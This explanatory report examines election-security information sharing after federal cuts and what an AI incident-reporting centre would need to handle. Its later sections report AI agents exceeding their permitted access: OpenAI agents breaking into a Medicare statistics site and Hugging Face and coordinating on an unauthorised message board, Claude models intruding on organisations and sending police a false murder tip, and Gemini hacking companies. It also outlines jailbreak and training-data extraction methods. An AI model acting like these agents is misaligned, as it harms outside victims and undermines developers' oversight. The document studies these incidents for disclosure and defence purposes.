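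John Gilligan, CIS's chief executive, disputed this. He blamed a rushed spending review by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which he said had relied on AI. He sent CISA a detailed rebuttal but got no reply. Robert Beach, a Florida city official on the MS-ISAC's executive committee, told Cybersecurity Dive that more than 90 percent of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributed came from the MS-ISAC. Beach wanted the funding restored, but if his figure was roughly right, CISA was ending funding for the main source of the information it planned to share on its own.

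The Center for Internet Security (CIS) posted a notice that it "no longer supports the EI-ISAC", though it later revived the center with members' fees. CIS also spent about $1 million a month of its own money on the MS-ISAC work that had lost funding. The rest of the federal agreement still paid for some Albert sensors and for malicious-domain blocking, according to its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. That agreement ended on September 30, 2025.

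CISA said it had "transitioned to a new model" of grants, free tools and advice, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). But in August the government had barred states and localities from spending the main cybersecurity grant on MS-ISAC membership. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" coming soon to replace the free services.

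### Paying members

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) began charging for MS-ISAC membership in June 2025, and election offices had to buy it to keep their EI-ISAC benefits. The prices below come from CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Membership for one office | Free | $1,495 a year for budgets under $25 million, rising to $29,995 for budgets over $1 billion |
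| Membership for a whole state | Free | $175,000 a year for under 1 million people; $850,000 for 15 to 25 million |
| Albert sensor | Federal money covered about a fifth of sensors | From $930 a month, or $1,130 with hardware |
| Endpoint protection | Free for offices with federal funding | $54 to $72 per device a year |
| Election Day contact | Live online situation room | Written updates every two hours in 2025; a new room planned for 2026 |

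Offices that do not pay still get some warnings, but later. CIS publishes its threat analysis about two weeks after members receive it, once staff have removed anything sensitive, and typically posts security advisories within 72 hours. A two-week-old warning is little help if an attacker tries the same method on many offices in one afternoon.

Before the cuts, the MS-ISAC had about 19,000 members. By the time the federal agreement ended, only about 2,000 local governments had signed up to pay, and Gilligan said two-thirds of states considered the price too high. Route Fifty's *It's not over* (2026) reported in February that about 3,000 individual organizations had joined. Fourteen states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., had bought full membership or were about to, and eight more states had paid to cover only their state agencies.

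Neither Michigan nor Wisconsin was on either list, and Minnesota had covered only its state agencies. Those three states have most of the country's township election offices, which means many of the offices that the free service could help most would have had to pay the fee themselves. Paul Lux, the Florida election supervisor who chaired the EI-ISAC, told Governing that finding an extra $1,000 was "nearly impossible" for some of them. CIS waives the first year's fee for organizations with budgets under $25 million that cannot afford it.

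The timing made things worse because many states had already set their budgets when CIS announced the fees. Local governments held off joining while they waited to see whether their state would pay. In September 2025, Washington's secretary of state agreed to pay for all 39 of the state's county election offices, according to Shoreline Area News (2025).

CIS presents the change as a success, reporting that paid memberships cover nearly 28,000 organizations, well above the old peak. That figure includes every organization eligible under a statewide plan, whether or not it has signed up. Marci Andino, the EI-ISAC's executive director, told Parks that it was a struggle to let offices know their state had already paid for them. Lux counted about 500 paying election offices in late 2025, and by June 2026 the center put its membership at less than 20 percent of the earlier level.

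Some of the offices that left may have been inactive members, so membership probably fell more than use did. Still, Gilligan acknowledged that the quality of the MS-ISAC's information might drop slightly with fewer members reporting.

Charging members is normal for an ISAC. Denise Anderson, who chairs the National Council of ISACs, told The Record that almost all the centers in industries such as health care and finance fund themselves through dues and other income. A hospital chain or a bank can treat the fee as a minor business expense, but a township clerk may have to ask a town board for it.

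### What states could buy

Election offices hired private companies to replace much of what CISA had provided. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026), Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, expected to spend roughly $250,000 on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. His office also paid private firms to run the kind of exercises CISA used to organize.

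Simon could not find a substitute for federal intelligence briefings, which he said were "not something that we can just go to a store and buy". Georgia's Brad Raffensperger said his state received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. Both men spoke to NOTUS for *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. By then, CISA had lost about a third of its staff, and the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had also cut their election security work. The federal government therefore probably had less to tell the states, even if it had wanted to share more.

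States also found it hard to replace live contact with one another. In November 2025 they held elections without a national situation room for the first time in years, because CIS had run the room on a platform DHS provided. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, told Governing that the room had been useful in 2024, when her cybersecurity director received warnings about harmful websites in time to block them.

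Some Republican officials saw less harm. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA had kept reviewing his public websites for free throughout Trump's second term. He acknowledged the cutbacks but said he saw the agency "as a resource and not as a service provider". His office had also benefited from hiring a departing CISA election adviser, which not every state could do. Missouri's Denny Hoskins told NOTUS that he was not concerned and had "the utmost confidence" in Trump's administration, although he said hackers attacked his office's files every day.

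Party affiliation explains only part of the difference. Raffensperger and Lux are Republicans too, and both missed the federal help. Simon, a Democrat, thought the states were much better prepared than in 2016 despite the cuts.

### The Arizona candidate portal

Hackers broke into a server at the Arizona secretary of state's office on June 23, 2025, two days after the United States bombed Iran. The server ran a portal where candidates could create profiles and upload photographs. The hackers uploaded an image file containing code for taking over the server, according to CyberScoop's *After website hack, Arizona election officials unload on Trump’s CISA*. They then replaced candidates' photographs on the results pages for elections from 2016 to 2024 with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of Iran's Islamic Republic.

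Security software flagged the server quickly, but the office didn't learn about the altered results pages until the next day, when a member of the public pointed them out. Staff took the portal offline, and the attackers kept trying to get back in for the rest of the week. The voter rolls and vote totals were on other systems. Arizona officials said the attackers got no voter data and expressed "moderate confidence" that Iran or its affiliates were responsible, according to Votebeat's *Hackers who breached Arizona election website aimed at other targets, too* (2025).

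Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, decided not to alert CISA immediately. His office worked instead with the state's Department of Homeland Security, the National Guard and a private security company. Fontes said the administration had "politicized and weakened" CISA and that he no longer trusted it to cooperate in good faith. The state homeland security department did send CISA an internet address the attackers had used, to see whether the agency knew anything about it, but did not say which office they had hit. CIS had also left victims' names out of its warnings to other offices, but CISA was the agency that would once have helped the victim.

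Arizona officials talked to other states' election security staff through the National Association of Secretaries of State and learned that the same attackers had also tried to attack those states. With the EI-ISAC weakened, comparing incidents across states depended on which officials happened to be in touch with each other.

Accounts differ on what CISA did. A DHS spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arizona had asked for help in late June and that CISA had since provided "direct assistance". The Arizona Secretary of State's Office's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026) says that the office made sure DHS knew of the attack but contained it without meaningful help from CISA. Both accounts could be largely true if the state's homeland security department dealt with CISA while Fontes kept his distance.

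The Arizona Daily Independent's *Complaint Filed Against Secretary of State Fontes* reports that Republican state legislator John Gillette accused Fontes of breaking federal law by failing to address the attack properly, and filed a complaint with CISA. DHS had always promised that states could choose whether to work with it. The network was built on that freedom, and Fontes was using it. But his critics had a reasonable point, because an official who delays a report to CISA can leave other states uninformed, as DHS did in 2016.

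The portal was old, and Fontes's office asked for about $10 million to modernize its systems. In early 2026 a legislative committee approved $650,000 for temporary monitoring. In *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026), Fontes said Arizona now relied on a "loose and often informal network" with other states and law enforcement, which he considered much weaker than a proper federal partnership.

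### Distrust of DHS

In 2017 state officials had feared that DHS would use security help to take control of elections, and by 2026 many feared that the administration would use their information against them. Matt Crane, the former Colorado clerk whom CISA's first leaders had won over, now runs the state association of local election officials. He told Parks that he was "actively discouraging" counties from sharing information with the federal government because he did not trust it to keep the information confidential. He also pointed out that Heather Honey, DHS's lead official for elections, had a history of spreading false claims about elections.

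The dispute over voter rolls made this fear more plausible. In July 2025 the Justice Department demanded Arizona's full voter registration list, including birth dates and parts of Social Security numbers. Arizona refused, and the department sued in January 2026. A federal judge dismissed the case in April, one of 21 rulings against similar demands, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's Office. A security assessment differs from a voter list, but it shows where an election system is weak. An official who expects the administration to challenge an unwelcome result has good reason not to share an assessment with it.

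The Justice Department made matters worse in July 2026 by threatening, in a letter to all 50 states, to prosecute any election official who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. The White House also fired both Democratic members of the Election Assistance Commission. A week later, on July 17, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA could help states again. But in the same remarks, he demanded that states check their voter rolls against a DHS database and threatened to withhold grants from those that refused.

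CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, and another senior official held a call with state election officials on August 10. One official asked why states should trust CISA "when your boss says that he wants to jail us", Landers and Adams reported for PBS. Another called the briefing "security theater". Fontes told them, "I don't trust you" (Nissenbaum, 2026). Andersen and his colleague promised physical and cybersecurity assessments on request, but were noncommittal about exercises, penetration tests and intelligence briefings.

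In October, ProPublica reported that Trump appointees had asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine*, republished by Salon). Looking for flaws in voting machines is legitimate, and Halderman's tests in Georgia led to a patch. But the manufacturer and the states can fix only the flaws they hear about, and they would have no assurance of hearing about flaws found in a secret federal test.

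Few officials ruled out working with the federal government altogether. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, according to *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lux expected election officials to eventually let DHS back in, but to keep it "at arm's length".

### Congress's money and a late plan

Congress had tried to restore the EI-ISAC through a statement accompanying the DHS spending law of April 30, 2026. The statement directed CISA to continue the election security work it had funded in 2024, including the EI-ISAC and an election adviser in each region. Agencies traditionally follow such statements, but courts generally do not treat them as legally binding.

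On September 2, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, two senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections, complained in a letter that CISA had still not given the center any of the more than $39.6 million Congress had appropriated. The letter, published by Padilla's office (2026), gave DHS a week to explain the delay. Padilla had questioned the critical infrastructure designation in 2017, when he was California's secretary of state, but he was now asking DHS to do more. The appropriation is far larger than the roughly $1 million the EI-ISAC lost in February 2025, so Congress probably meant it for CISA's wider election program as well.

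CISA published its election security plan on September 24, 40 days before the midterms and more than a month after Mullin had promised it. The 13-page document covers software flaws, attacks on voter databases, insider threats and bomb threats, and lists services CISA would offer. It does not mention any specific threat that year from Russia, China or Iran, although the United States was at war with Iran. The plan states that DHS had "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials, but several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that the exercises and penetration tests they used to get had not been available.

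Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, had wanted federal money so that the state's taxpayers would not have to pay for cybersecurity. "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort," he said in the ABC News report. Offices would have struggled to use even a generous offer so late, since they need time to arrange a test and fix any problems found.

### The 2026 midterms

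On Election Day 2024, CISA ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. It was expected to be largely absent on November 3, 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The EI-ISAC had planned a new online situation room for all its members, without anyone from DHS.

The center reported limited threats that day. A bomb threat briefly forced voters at an Ohio polling place to vote outdoors, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to the web page where voters look up ballot drop boxes. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts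 had received no reports of a foreign influence operation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*).

The federal interference that many officials feared did not happen either. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026) considers whether the courts, officials' preparations or the scale of the Republican defeat prevented it. *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (Verified Voting, 2026) favors preparation as the explanation. A decisive result may also have made hacking less worthwhile, because false claims about a few thousand votes matter most in a close race.

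The quiet election day shows that states could hold a national election without much help from CISA and with a much smaller EI-ISAC. An attack that stopped voting in many places would have been obvious, and there was none, so predictions of immediate disaster were wrong.

But this is weak evidence that the federal money had been wasted, because a quiet Election Day, like the one in 2024, shows little about what the center contributed. Suppose a serious attack had a 10 percent chance of succeeding with the full network and a 20 percent chance without it. The cuts would have doubled the risk, but voters would still have had a quiet election four times out of five. States were also still using defenses they had built with federal help, such as monitored networks and trained staff, which will weaken gradually.

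The reports are harder to interpret than those from 2024, because far fewer offices belonged to the center. If a township clerk whose office had left saw a suspicious login, the EI-ISAC might never have heard about it.

Because of the fees, however, researchers could now compare how quickly local offices fix known flaws in states that bought full membership and in similar states that did not. Evaluators used to lack such a comparison. Because state officials decided whether to buy membership, the results would depend less on which clerks care about security, although states that can afford the fee may also spend more on other defenses.

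## What would an AI center have to handle?

Most reports to the EI-ISAC came from election offices that outsiders had targeted. An AI center would also hear from companies whose own systems had intruded on someone else, sometimes before the victim knew. In 2026, several companies had to notify victims of such intrusions and had no agreed way to do it. Some victims heard within two weeks, while others waited months.

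### An email to Services Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model as an agent that carried out long tasks by itself. One task was to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia) the agent got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance program. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, according to the company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

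Neither organization noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing billions of old agent runs and had documented it by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released in the Australian parliament. Four weeks later, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on September 10, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check it once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

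The agency's security team confirmed on September 15 that the flaw the agent had used was real, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites The Guardian. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that by September 24 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was complaining publicly that OpenAI had taken too long.

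OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, since it took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and another four to report it. But the delay in Australia resembles what happened in 2016, when warnings reached American IT departments and went no further for weeks or months. A center that knew whom to call at Services Australia could have saved several days in September, but it could not have shortened the first eight weeks, when nobody knew about the intrusion.

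OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay was risky because the flaw was apparently open for at least 12 weeks to anyone else who found it. Even after the wait, the email was wrong about credentials, such as passwords. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing any, but in its public statement on September 28, it said the agent had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed those credentials. A center would therefore need to accept early reports that may be mistaken, and make sure corrections reach everyone who received the original.

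In the same statement, OpenAI described its agents' activity on the websites of three other Australian bodies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. Whether that belongs in an incident report is debatable, and a center would have to decide many such cases.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

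OpenAI searched for past intrusions because Hugging Face had detected one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an AI agent in its systems in July 2026 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they linked the alert to the break-in the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By July 21, OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public.

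Hugging Face, like Georgia in the firewall dispute, could see suspicious activity that only the other side could explain. The explanation took seven months in Georgia but came five days after Hugging Face's announcement. A victim's report can be useful even when it names no culprit, because the company responsible may recognize its own system in the description.

OpenAI also had an earlier chance to catch the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant that finding was. An outside center cannot pass on a warning that one team at the company has not shared with another.

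OpenAI had to contact several organizations besides Hugging Face. In updates to its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had reported previously unknown software flaws to the company whose product its agents had exploited. It also said the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. The software company needed enough technical detail to write a patch, while the account holders mainly needed to know to change their passwords. Other AI developers needed a description of the behavior so they could search their own records for it. A center that sent everyone the same report would give some recipients too little detail and others too much.

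OpenAI then let outsiders examine part of the evidence. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

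The investigators say that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That period excluded the activity OpenAI's own staff saw in May. Independent investigation can help, as the inspector general's did in Georgia, but an inspector general does not need the agency's permission to look at another month's records.

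On September 5 OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had also posted messages on several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. Company officials had known for weeks. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI responded that AI companies had no agreed rules for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what developers intended. That was true, but OpenAI could have told the wiki's owner without an industry standard.

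### Anthropic, Google and the Philadelphia police

OpenAI's July disclosure helped Anthropic find incidents of its own. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching records of 141,006 security tests of its Claude models. Within a day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says the company contacted the three organizations on July 27. By the time of publication it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

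This is the best evidence from 2026 that sharing incident reports between developers works. The FBI's August 2016 alert similarly prompted states to search their logs. Anthropic's first search, like some of the states' searches, was incomplete. Anthropic says that in August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. It told the affected parties and extended the search to roughly 481 million records.

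Anthropic took much longer to handle a smaller incident. On July 18 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the Philadelphia police's online form to submit a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

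The Philadelphia police system marked Claude's fake murder tip as spam, and no detective received it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) put the delay at two months. The public learned of the tip on October 9, nearly three months after Claude sent it. The police had had the tip since July but could not tell that an AI had written it. If it had seemed credible, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

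Google's handling of a similar incident is the hardest to defend. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A company may have good reason to delay a public announcement, as long as it has told the victims. But other developers would probably have wanted to check their own tests for the same problem, and they could not know to do so until they heard about the incident.

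### What an incident report has to do

In most of these cases, only the developer had records that could explain what had happened. When an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, the deployer will often be the only one with such records, because it chose the task and gave the agent access. The developer can stop the agent, and only the victim can repair its own systems. The victim needs a phone call within hours if the agent is still running. A delay of a day or two matters less when the event is months old, though the victim still has to change passwords and check for damage.

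Most of the people harmed had no connection to the AI industry. Election offices could join the EI-ISAC in advance because everyone knew which offices ran elections, but nobody could have predicted that an AI developer would need a contact in the Philadelphia homicide unit. A center whose members are AI companies could share lessons among them, but it would need another way to reach victims, such as through national cyber agencies that already have contacts in many organizations.

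Publishing too much can hurt the victim again, by naming it or by describing a flaw it has not fixed. Anthropic withheld most of its records of the July cases to protect the organizations involved. Such secrecy also protects the developer's reputation. To protect only the victim, a center could tell members how the agent behaved and which safeguards failed, while leaving out the victim.

The number of reports could also be a problem. In September Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. By comparison, the EI-ISAC received about 50 reports on Election Day 2024. Many of the AI cases are probably as minor as an agent downloading public statistics by an odd route, but someone has to check each one. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and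 investigate the most serious in depth. A center could then take full reports on the serious cases and only counts of the rest.

### Misuse reports

When a person uses an AI model to commit a crime, the company that runs the model can see the requests, but the victim sees a phishing email or a break-in and usually cannot tell that AI was involved. Developers have published reports on misuse for several years, mostly describing accounts they have banned. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024.

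A developer can ban an account quickly, but the person behind it can open another or go to a competitor. OpenAI noted in the same report that some groups were already using several companies' models. Other developers therefore need to know what the attacker's accounts looked like, just as other counties needed the hostile internet address. Otherwise, each company has to discover the same attacker separately.

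Companies do share some of this information. In November 2024 Meta said that information from OpenAI had helped it disrupt a scam compound in Cambodia, which appeared to be using ChatGPT to write and translate messages to potential victims. OpenAI could see the scammers composing the messages, and Meta could see the accounts that sent them. This worked because the two companies' security teams were in touch, but a small developer or a bank might not have known whom to ask.

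Anthropic's 2025 reports describe more fully what happens after a discovery. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new tool to detect similar activity, and gave technical details of the attack to the authorities.

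The next month Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of which the group broke into. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities and "notified affected entities as appropriate". It published its account in November. That wording left Anthropic to decide which targets to notify, and a target that heard nothing could not know whether the attack on it had failed or Anthropic had judged it unimportant.

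Security specialists complained that Anthropic's public account of the espionage contained no list of internet addresses or malicious files that other organizations could search for. That was a serious omission from a warning, though perhaps reasonable in a public document, because attackers who see their addresses on a list will change them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, which exists for this situation, Anthropic could have given a list marked amber to organizations that needed it and published a general description for everyone.

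A misuse report also contains material that the EI-ISAC seldom had to handle. An election office reported strangers who had attacked it, but an AI developer reports its own customers, and the evidence is what they typed in private. Some of those customers will be innocent, since a security researcher testing a defense can ask for the same code as a criminal. If one company shared its mistaken suspicion with all the others, the researcher could lose access to all of them at once. Sharing details of how a developer caught someone is also risky, because other offenders could learn what to avoid.

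OpenAI's reports also cover influence operations, in which a government or company uses fake accounts to spread political messages. An ISAC that passed those reports to social media companies would be doing something close to switchboarding. An AI center's designers would have to decide at the start whether to accept such reports. Given the election network's experience, it would be safer to limit the center to fraud, hacking and physical threats.

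### Why retraining a model is not a patch

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. In 2026 the security company Varonis found one in a Google service that businesses use to build chatbots, and Google patched it, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Google also fixed three flaws in features of its Gemini assistant after the security company Tenable disclosed them to Google. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works for these flaws much as it does for flaws in other software.

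Flaws in the model itself are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines in a piece of software, change them, and check that the attack no longer works. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can point to the ones that make it respond to a particular jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse examples of the jailbreak, which makes the attack less likely to work. But a rewording may still succeed, and the training may also change the model's answers to harmless questions.

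Confirming that a fix has worked is also hard, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Suppose retraining cuts a jailbreak's success rate to one in 1,000. A tester who tried it 100 times would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the flaw was gone. An attacker who automated 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

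Developers can instead put a filter around the model to block known attacks, but this leaves the underlying flaw in place. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output text it had memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, a common waiting period before disclosing software flaws. They pointed out that blocking requests to repeat a word stops that attack, but the model still contains the memorized text, which someone could extract another way.

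An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone in an afternoon, while Georgia would have had to update each of its voting machines by hand. But a change that blocks an attack could also break products that deployers have built on the model, so they would want some notice. Giving them notice means telling more people about the flaw before the developer has dealt with it.

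### One flaw, several developers

The ImageCast X flaws were in one manufacturer's product, but a jailbreak may work on models from several competing companies, which have trained them on similar text by similar methods. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of characters that made small, freely available models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models they could not inspect. The attacks worked up to 84 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude.

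Those models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The low figure for Claude shows that a flaw does not automatically carry over from one model to another. But someone who finds a jailbreak in one model has good reason to suspect that it works on others, and needs to tell several competing companies at about the same time. If one company announces its fix first, attackers can try the method on the other companies' models.

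The most detailed proposals for handling reports of AI flaws come from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, who specialize in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They argue that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting in software security. They recommend that researchers follow agreed rules for testing systems without harming anyone, and use a standard report form that records, among other things, which versions of a system the flaw affects and which of the developer's policies it violates.

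Developers would invite reports on a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that are not conventional security holes. They would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed the rules. Looking for jailbreaks often violates a company's terms of use, so without that promise a careful researcher has a reason to say nothing or publish anonymously.

Their remaining proposal, the closest to an ISAC, is shared infrastructure that would route each report to everyone the flaw may affect, including other developers and the companies that build products on their models. Researchers would no longer have to guess which other models have the same flaw, or find a contact at each developer.

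Routing reports faster does not make models easier to repair, however, and it does not settle when to publish them. A 90-day disclosure deadline can usefully push a company to act when it is able to write a patch. The deadline makes less sense for a flaw that no developer knows how to remove, because publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak would help attackers when users have no fix to install. A general description of the method, with its success rate before and after retraining, would at least let deployers decide how much to trust the model. Sending working jailbreaks to every member of a large center would be a mistake, since even the EI-ISAC's emails sometimes leaked.

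### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that a developer is running the model and can see how people use it. Many developers publish models for anyone to download. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer cannot notice misuse, ban the user or change the copy. The user can also weaken the model's safeguards with some further training.

In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. This worm adapts its strategy as it moves between devices. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than OpenAI's July incident. A criminal who released such a worm would have no account that anyone could close. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover all the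 organizations that distribute and deploy these models, because developers cannot easily observe incidents involving them.

That chain includes websites that host models for download, cloud companies that rent out computers to run them, and businesses that build them into products. Cloud companies and deployers may see some of what a developer cannot, so the gap is smaller for models on rented computers than for those on a criminal's own machine. When a criminal uses their own machine, the first evidence will come from victims and from security companies that examine the malicious software. Election offices also had to work without the attackers' records. An Albert sensor monitors a network for the effects of an attack, and can detect a known pattern whichever model produced it.

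Flaws in downloadable models are even harder to deal with than misuse. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one remains on every computer where someone has saved it. Nobody has a list of those computers, whereas Georgia knew where its voting machines were. Keeping such a flaw secret for long may do little good, because the people who would exploit it can study the model themselves, while deployers who don't know about it will keep using the old version.

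Even if downloadable models could be withdrawn, defenders would lose them too. Hugging Face's security team had already begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models of its own when OpenAI's staff contacted the company in July.

### Incidents, misuse and flaws beside their election counterparts

The table pairs each kind of AI report with the closest thing the election network handled.

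| Report | Who sees it first | Who is harmed | Who can fix it | How fast | What is risky to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI incident** | Usually the developer or deployer; sometimes the victim | Often an outsider with no link to the AI company | The developer or deployer stops the agent; the victim repairs its systems | Hours if the agent is still running; days if it has stopped | The victim's name and any flaw it has not fixed |
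| *Break-in at a county election office* | The county or its Albert sensor | The county and its voters | The county, with help from CIS | Minutes to hours | The county's name |
| **Misuse report** | The company running the model; nobody, if the model is on a private computer | The people the user targets | The company bans the account; targets defend themselves | Hours, before the user moves to another model | Customers' private messages and how the company caught them |
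| *Phishing email or hostile internet address* | The office that receives the attack | Any office the attacker tries next | Each office, by blocking the sender or address | Minutes to hours | Little, once CIS has removed the office's name |
| **Model vulnerability** | An outside researcher or the developer | Users and deployers of every model with the flaw | Each developer, often only partly; nobody can recall downloaded copies | Developers immediately; deployers before a change; the public later | Wording that still works |
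| *Flaw in a voting machine* | An outside researcher | Voters in every state that uses the machine | The manufacturer, then the officials who certify and install the patch | Months, or years if a state delays | Technical details before a patch is ready |

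## Which bodies already collect or share AI incident reports?

If an AI developer discovers in December 2026 that one of its agents has broken into a stranger's computers, it can tell several organizations, but none of them has an established responsibility to find and contact the victim. The most developed government program, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws. Most of the alternatives are still plans, accept reports only from their own members, or depend on the press. The table shows the arrangements in early December, as far as the organizers have explained them.

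| Body | Who may submit | What | Who sees it | What follows | Who pays | Operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, a planned federal and industry center | Undecided; probably AI companies | AI security threats | Probably members and federal agencies | Warnings to infrastructure operators | Undecided | No |
| CISA, under its 2025 playbook | Developers, deployers and other partners | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | CISA and whoever the sender allows | CISA checks the report and may warn others | Federal budget | Yes, with far fewer staff |
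| Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse | Anyone | Software flaws | Analysts, then the software's maker | A request to fix the flaw, not an order | Existing federal budgets | Yes, since July 2026 |
| White House AI task force | AI developers | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal officials | Undecided | Federal budget | Reporting system still in design |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | Member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | Each company decides for itself | Member companies | Yes, since 2025 |
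| Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry proposal | Undecided | AI security incidents and near misses | Affected organizations; the public gets the lessons | Joint analysis and advice | Undecided | No |
| AI Incident Database, a public website | Anyone, though most entries come from news reports | Harm or near harm from AI | Everyone | Editors add it to an archive | A nonprofit that takes donations | Yes |
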